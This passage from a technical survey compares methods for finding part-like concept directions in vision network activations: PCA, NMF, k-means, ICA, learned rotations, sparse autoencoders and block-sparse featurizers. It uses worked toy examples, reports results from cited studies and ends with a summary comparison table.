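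Collins and colleagues also scored each direction against the part it matched best. The average score was highest with three to five directions, varied between runs with different starting values, and was distinctly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks. They report no scores for PCA on the same images, so their results show that NMF can find large parts, but not how much better it does so than PCA. With $k=5$, their NMF implementation took less than a millisecond per image on a graphics card.

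### One concept per position

Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping Plato's Cave* that k-means is much easier to interpret than methods with less sparse weights, because it assigns each position to a single cluster. They chose it over PCA and NMF for a classifier that represents each object as a three-dimensional box covered in feature vectors. They wanted concepts that correspond to parts, but compared the methods on accuracy, sparsity and how well the concepts preserved the distribution of the features, none of which measures whether a concept matches a part.

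With three clusters, k-means solves the eye-and-ear example perfectly, with one cluster each for eyes, ears and background. With two, it does worse than NMF because it finds only one of the parts and merges the other with the background. That grouping has a squared error per position of 1.42, compared with 1.60 for grouping eyes with ears. K-means always needs a cluster for the background, and a scene with grass, sky and a wall may need several.

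K-means also separates strong responses from weak ones. A faint ear at (0, 1) is closer to the background at (0, 0) than to the ear centre at (0, 4), so it joins the background cluster. Dividing each vector by its length avoids this, which may be one reason Wang and colleagues found that step so important. A position that contains both an eye and an ear is a harder case, because it has to join one cluster or the other unless the combination has its own cluster.

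*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) compares k-means with PCA on a portrait of a woman with flowers. With three clusters, k-means separated her hair from the flowers, and with ten it also separated the upper flowers from the lower ones. PCA isolated only the face and merged the hair with the flowers. Using more than six components hardly changed its map.

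The display probably explains part of this difference, because Boubekki and colleagues labelled each position with the component that had the largest absolute score. In the eye-and-ear example, eyes score (2.83, 2.26) on the two components and ears score (−2.83, 2.26), so this rule puts both parts in the first segment, although their scores are easy to tell apart. The rule also makes later components almost invisible, because a component with a hundredth of the first one's variance has scores about a tenth as large and rarely has the largest score at any position. Clustering the PCA scores would have been a fairer comparison.

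The comparison also used a DINOv2 vision transformer, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. For convolutional networks, their own method joins the activations of several layers before clustering. They enlarge the coarser grids to match the finest one and rescale each layer so that none dominates. The maps followed the scene more closely with the last three blocks of a ResNet50 than with the last block alone. This step doesn't depend on k-means, so it could sharpen PCA's score maps too.

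### Independent scores instead of orthogonal directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent scores. It commonly starts with PCA, rescales every component to a variance of 1, and then rotates the axes. After the rescaling, the variance is the same in every direction, so it can no longer determine the axes. ICA instead uses the shape of the distribution, favoring axes whose scores are near zero at most positions and very large at a few.

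In the eye-and-ear example, ICA can choose the rotation that maximises the sum of the scores' fourth powers, which emphasises rare, large values. One of the resulting components scores eyes at 3.00, ears at −0.17 and background at −0.35. The other has the eye and ear scores swapped, so each component cleanly separates one part. Their directions in channel space are 84° apart instead of 90°, because ICA requires uncorrelated scores but not orthogonal directions.

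The small difference between ears and background arises because the parts are not independent, since an eye at one position makes an ear there less likely. Parts of the same animal can also occur together within one receptive field, and these stronger dependencies could make the components match the parts less closely. ICA also returns no more components than there are channels, and their signs are as arbitrary as PCA's.

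Most of the evidence for ICA in convolutional networks concerns stripes and colours. In the 2020 test on artificial stripe filters, only ICA recovered frequency, angle and phase. PCA missed the angle, and NMF found none of the three. Using six components instead of three did not change these results. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed the angle because its components must be orthogonal.

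Results for real filters make it less certain that orthogonality explains what PCA misses. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA with 16 components found the angle but missed the frequency and the contrast between green and red. In the second layer, it missed only the green–red contrast. If orthogonality is the cause, its effect depends on the filters and the number of components. The test does show that NMF should not rank first for every purpose, even though people found its directions the easiest to match to image regions. A property such as phase runs between two opposites, which PCA and ICA can represent as the two ends of one component, while an NMF component has only a positive end.

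Klindt and colleagues compared methods on a 256-channel layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On their automatic interpretability index, k-means averaged −0.0159 and the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. PCA, ICA and NMF also scored below k-means, but their results are shown only as box plots.

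Varying the number of clusters between 128 and 512 made little difference. The index fell sharply between one cluster centre and another, so the centres themselves seem to matter. However, the index is higher when the top images are similar, and k-means groups images by the similarity of their activations, which gives it an advantage over a method based on variation.

The study provides little evidence about parts. Klindt and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions, which removes the location of every feature. In a related test, they compared k-means with single channels using three kinds of image similarity. The advantage of k-means was largest for average colour, which doesn't test whether a method recognises parts such as ears, and smaller for class labels.

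### Rotating towards sparse responses

Like PCA, the 2023 method of Doumanoglou and colleagues uses orthogonal directions, but it does not rank them by variance. It starts with the directions of the individual channels and rotates them to make the responses sparser.

Each direction $w_i$ has a soft threshold that turns its score into a response $y_i$ between 0 and 1. The method divides each response by the sum of all responses at that position, giving shares $q_i$, and minimises their entropy:

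$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one direction has the whole response and 1 when two directions share it equally. In the eye-and-ear example, with a threshold of 1 and responses close to either 0 or 1, an eye scores 2.83 and 2.26 on the principal components. Both scores exceed the threshold, so the entropy is 1. On the original channels, the eye scores 4 and 0, so its entropy is close to 0. An ear has a low entropy on both sets of axes. Minimising the average entropy therefore favours the original channels, which PCA had rotated by 45°.

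Low entropy alone is not enough, because the shares ignore how strong the responses are. A position could have one very weak response and no others, and still have an entropy of zero. The method therefore adds three more terms:

- One rewards a strong response from the leading direction, so that every position belongs clearly to at least one concept.
- Another penalises directions that respond to too few positions. Without it, the total IoU of the directions fell below that of single channels on both ResNet18 and VGG16.
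- The last favours a wide margin between positions that respond and those that don't.

Doumanoglou and colleagues defend orthogonality with the example of "car" and "red". If the directions for these two independent concepts were less than 90° apart, the detectors would classify some cars as red just for being cars. Mutually exclusive concepts could have directions more than 90° apart, but a large set of directions can't all be much more than 90° from each other. When the researchers spread more than 64 vectors as far apart as they could, the vectors were close to orthogonal.

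Orthogonal detectors can also work for parts whose activation vectors are not orthogonal, as the first two channels did in the example with a shared third channel. A detector only needs to separate a part from everything else, so it doesn't have to point along the part's average activation. This helps explain why an orthogonal version of the method matched labels far better than PCA.

The method does not handle concepts that tend to occur together, such as a car and its door. This seriously limits its use for part detection, since every part occurs with its object. For example, the directions for "eye" and "head" cannot both respond at the same position without raising the entropy there.

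### More directions than channels

PCA, ICA and the learned rotation return at most as many directions as there are channels. K-means can return more, and Klindt and colleagues used up to 512 clusters for 256 channels, but it assigns each position to only one cluster. A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than channels and combine several at each position.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the output matches the input. Some versions keep only the $K$ largest values, while others add a penalty for large values.

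In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, when one feature is active, its own direction scores 1 and no other scores above 0.31. If the encoder subtracts 0.5 from each score and sets negative results to zero, only the correct direction stays active, at 0.5. The decoder then doubles this to restore the original value, so all five features can be recovered.

This fails when too many features are active together. Suppose two features whose directions are 144° apart occur at the same position. Each direction scores only 0.19, so the encoder misses both features. The direction halfway between them scores 0.62 and becomes active, although its feature is absent. Sparse autoencoders therefore rely on most concepts being absent from most positions. That assumption is plausible for parts such as ears, but less so for lighting or overall colour.

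In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with two modified forms of NMF on four vision models, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active directions. Because they train in batches, as other neural networks do, they can also use far more data. The researchers trained them on up to 250 million activation vectors in each of 50 passes.

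These autoencoders can learn quite different directions when trained twice with different random starting values, with an average similarity between runs of about 0.5 for one autoencoder trained on DINOv2. Fel and colleagues address this problem by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. They report that these archetypal autoencoders are about as stable as the older methods. A slightly relaxed version reconstructs the activations as accurately as a standard autoencoder.

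In the eye-and-ear example, the weighted averages fill the triangle with corners at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). PCA's first component, the eye-minus-ear direction, lies outside this triangle, so the constraint rules out contrasts of this kind. Archetypal directions can still mix parts, because the even mixture (2, 2) lies inside the triangle.

### Concepts as regions instead of directions

All these methods represent a concept by a single direction or centre. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that many visual concepts instead occupy a small subspace. For example, a curve can have any orientation, and no single direction in activation space describes every orientation. A sparse autoencoder has to cover such a concept with many separate directions.

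Block-sparse featurizers group the learned directions into blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a vector of coordinates for each block, keeps the few blocks with the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. The coordinates can be positive or negative. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its coordinates indicate which form the concept takes.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from a few known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. The data followed the assumption behind the blocks exactly, so this result shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that real networks satisfy it.

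Blocks described DINOv3's activations more compactly than single directions did, which is better evidence for the assumption. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that blocks of 16 directions rarely used more than about four effective dimensions, with an average between two and four across 32,000 concepts.

The most relevant result for convolutional networks concerns InceptionV1's curve detectors, which Gorton had extended with a sparse autoencoder. One block of coordinates captured the full rotation of a curve, while each channel and autoencoder direction responded to only some angles. Some channels respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°, and some of the block's coordinates vary in the same way.

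If parts behave similarly, looking for one direction per part may be the wrong approach. For a rabbit, a standard autoencoder had one direction for the ears and another for the face. The face block contained the eyes and nose as different regions. Judged by its length alone, the block would count as mixed, but its coordinates separate the parts. This resembles PCA's coloured pictures, where several components together distinguish the parts, and Fel and colleagues use PCA to draw the contents of each block. The axes within a block are arbitrary, so a person still has to work out which region corresponds to which part.

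Several blocks can also share one concept, a problem known as feature splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, propose a different rule for selecting active blocks and report that it significantly reduces splitting. They also allow blocks of different sizes, so a concept that varies in more ways could have a larger block.

### What better directions cannot add

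Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, argue that clustering or reconstructing a network's features is not enough to find parts. The coarseness of the feature grid supports this view. If an eye and the surrounding fur fall within the same position of a 14 × 14 grid, they share one activation vector, and no choice of directions can separate them.

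Collins and colleagues tried to recover the boundaries by adjusting their NMF maps to fit the original photographs. This raised the IoU for whole elephants from 0.65 to 0.76 but helped much less with parts. The IoU rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for cow legs and fell from 0.55 to 0.53 for a horse's neck and torso. Sharper outlines seem to help mainly where an object stands out from its background, since the border between a neck and a head often has no visible edge.

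The table compares the methods for a layer with $c$ channels.

| Method | Constraint | Sign | Number of directions | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Orthogonal directions, ranked by variance | Both signs; which end is positive is arbitrary | At most $c$ | One matrix factorisation | Contrasts and mixtures of parts |
| NMF | No negative entries | Positive only | Chosen in advance, usually few | Iterative but fast | Merges small parts; depends on $k$ and starting values |
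| k-means | One cluster per position | No signed scores | Chosen in advance, can exceed $c$ | Iterative; slow with very many positions | Loses weak or rare parts in the background |
| ICA | Uncorrelated scores, as independent as possible | Both signs; which end is positive is arbitrary | At most $c$ | PCA followed by an iterative rotation | Distorts parts that depend on one another |
| Learned rotation | Orthogonal directions with few responses per position | Only the high end counts | At most $c$ | Gradient training | Cannot handle a part and its object together |
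| Sparse autoencoder | Few active directions per position | Positive weights; directions can have both signs | Can exceed $c$ | Gradient training on large datasets | Splits concepts; directions change between runs |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Few active blocks per position | Both signs within a block | Can exceed $c$ | Gradient training on large datasets | Several parts in one block; concepts split between blocks |
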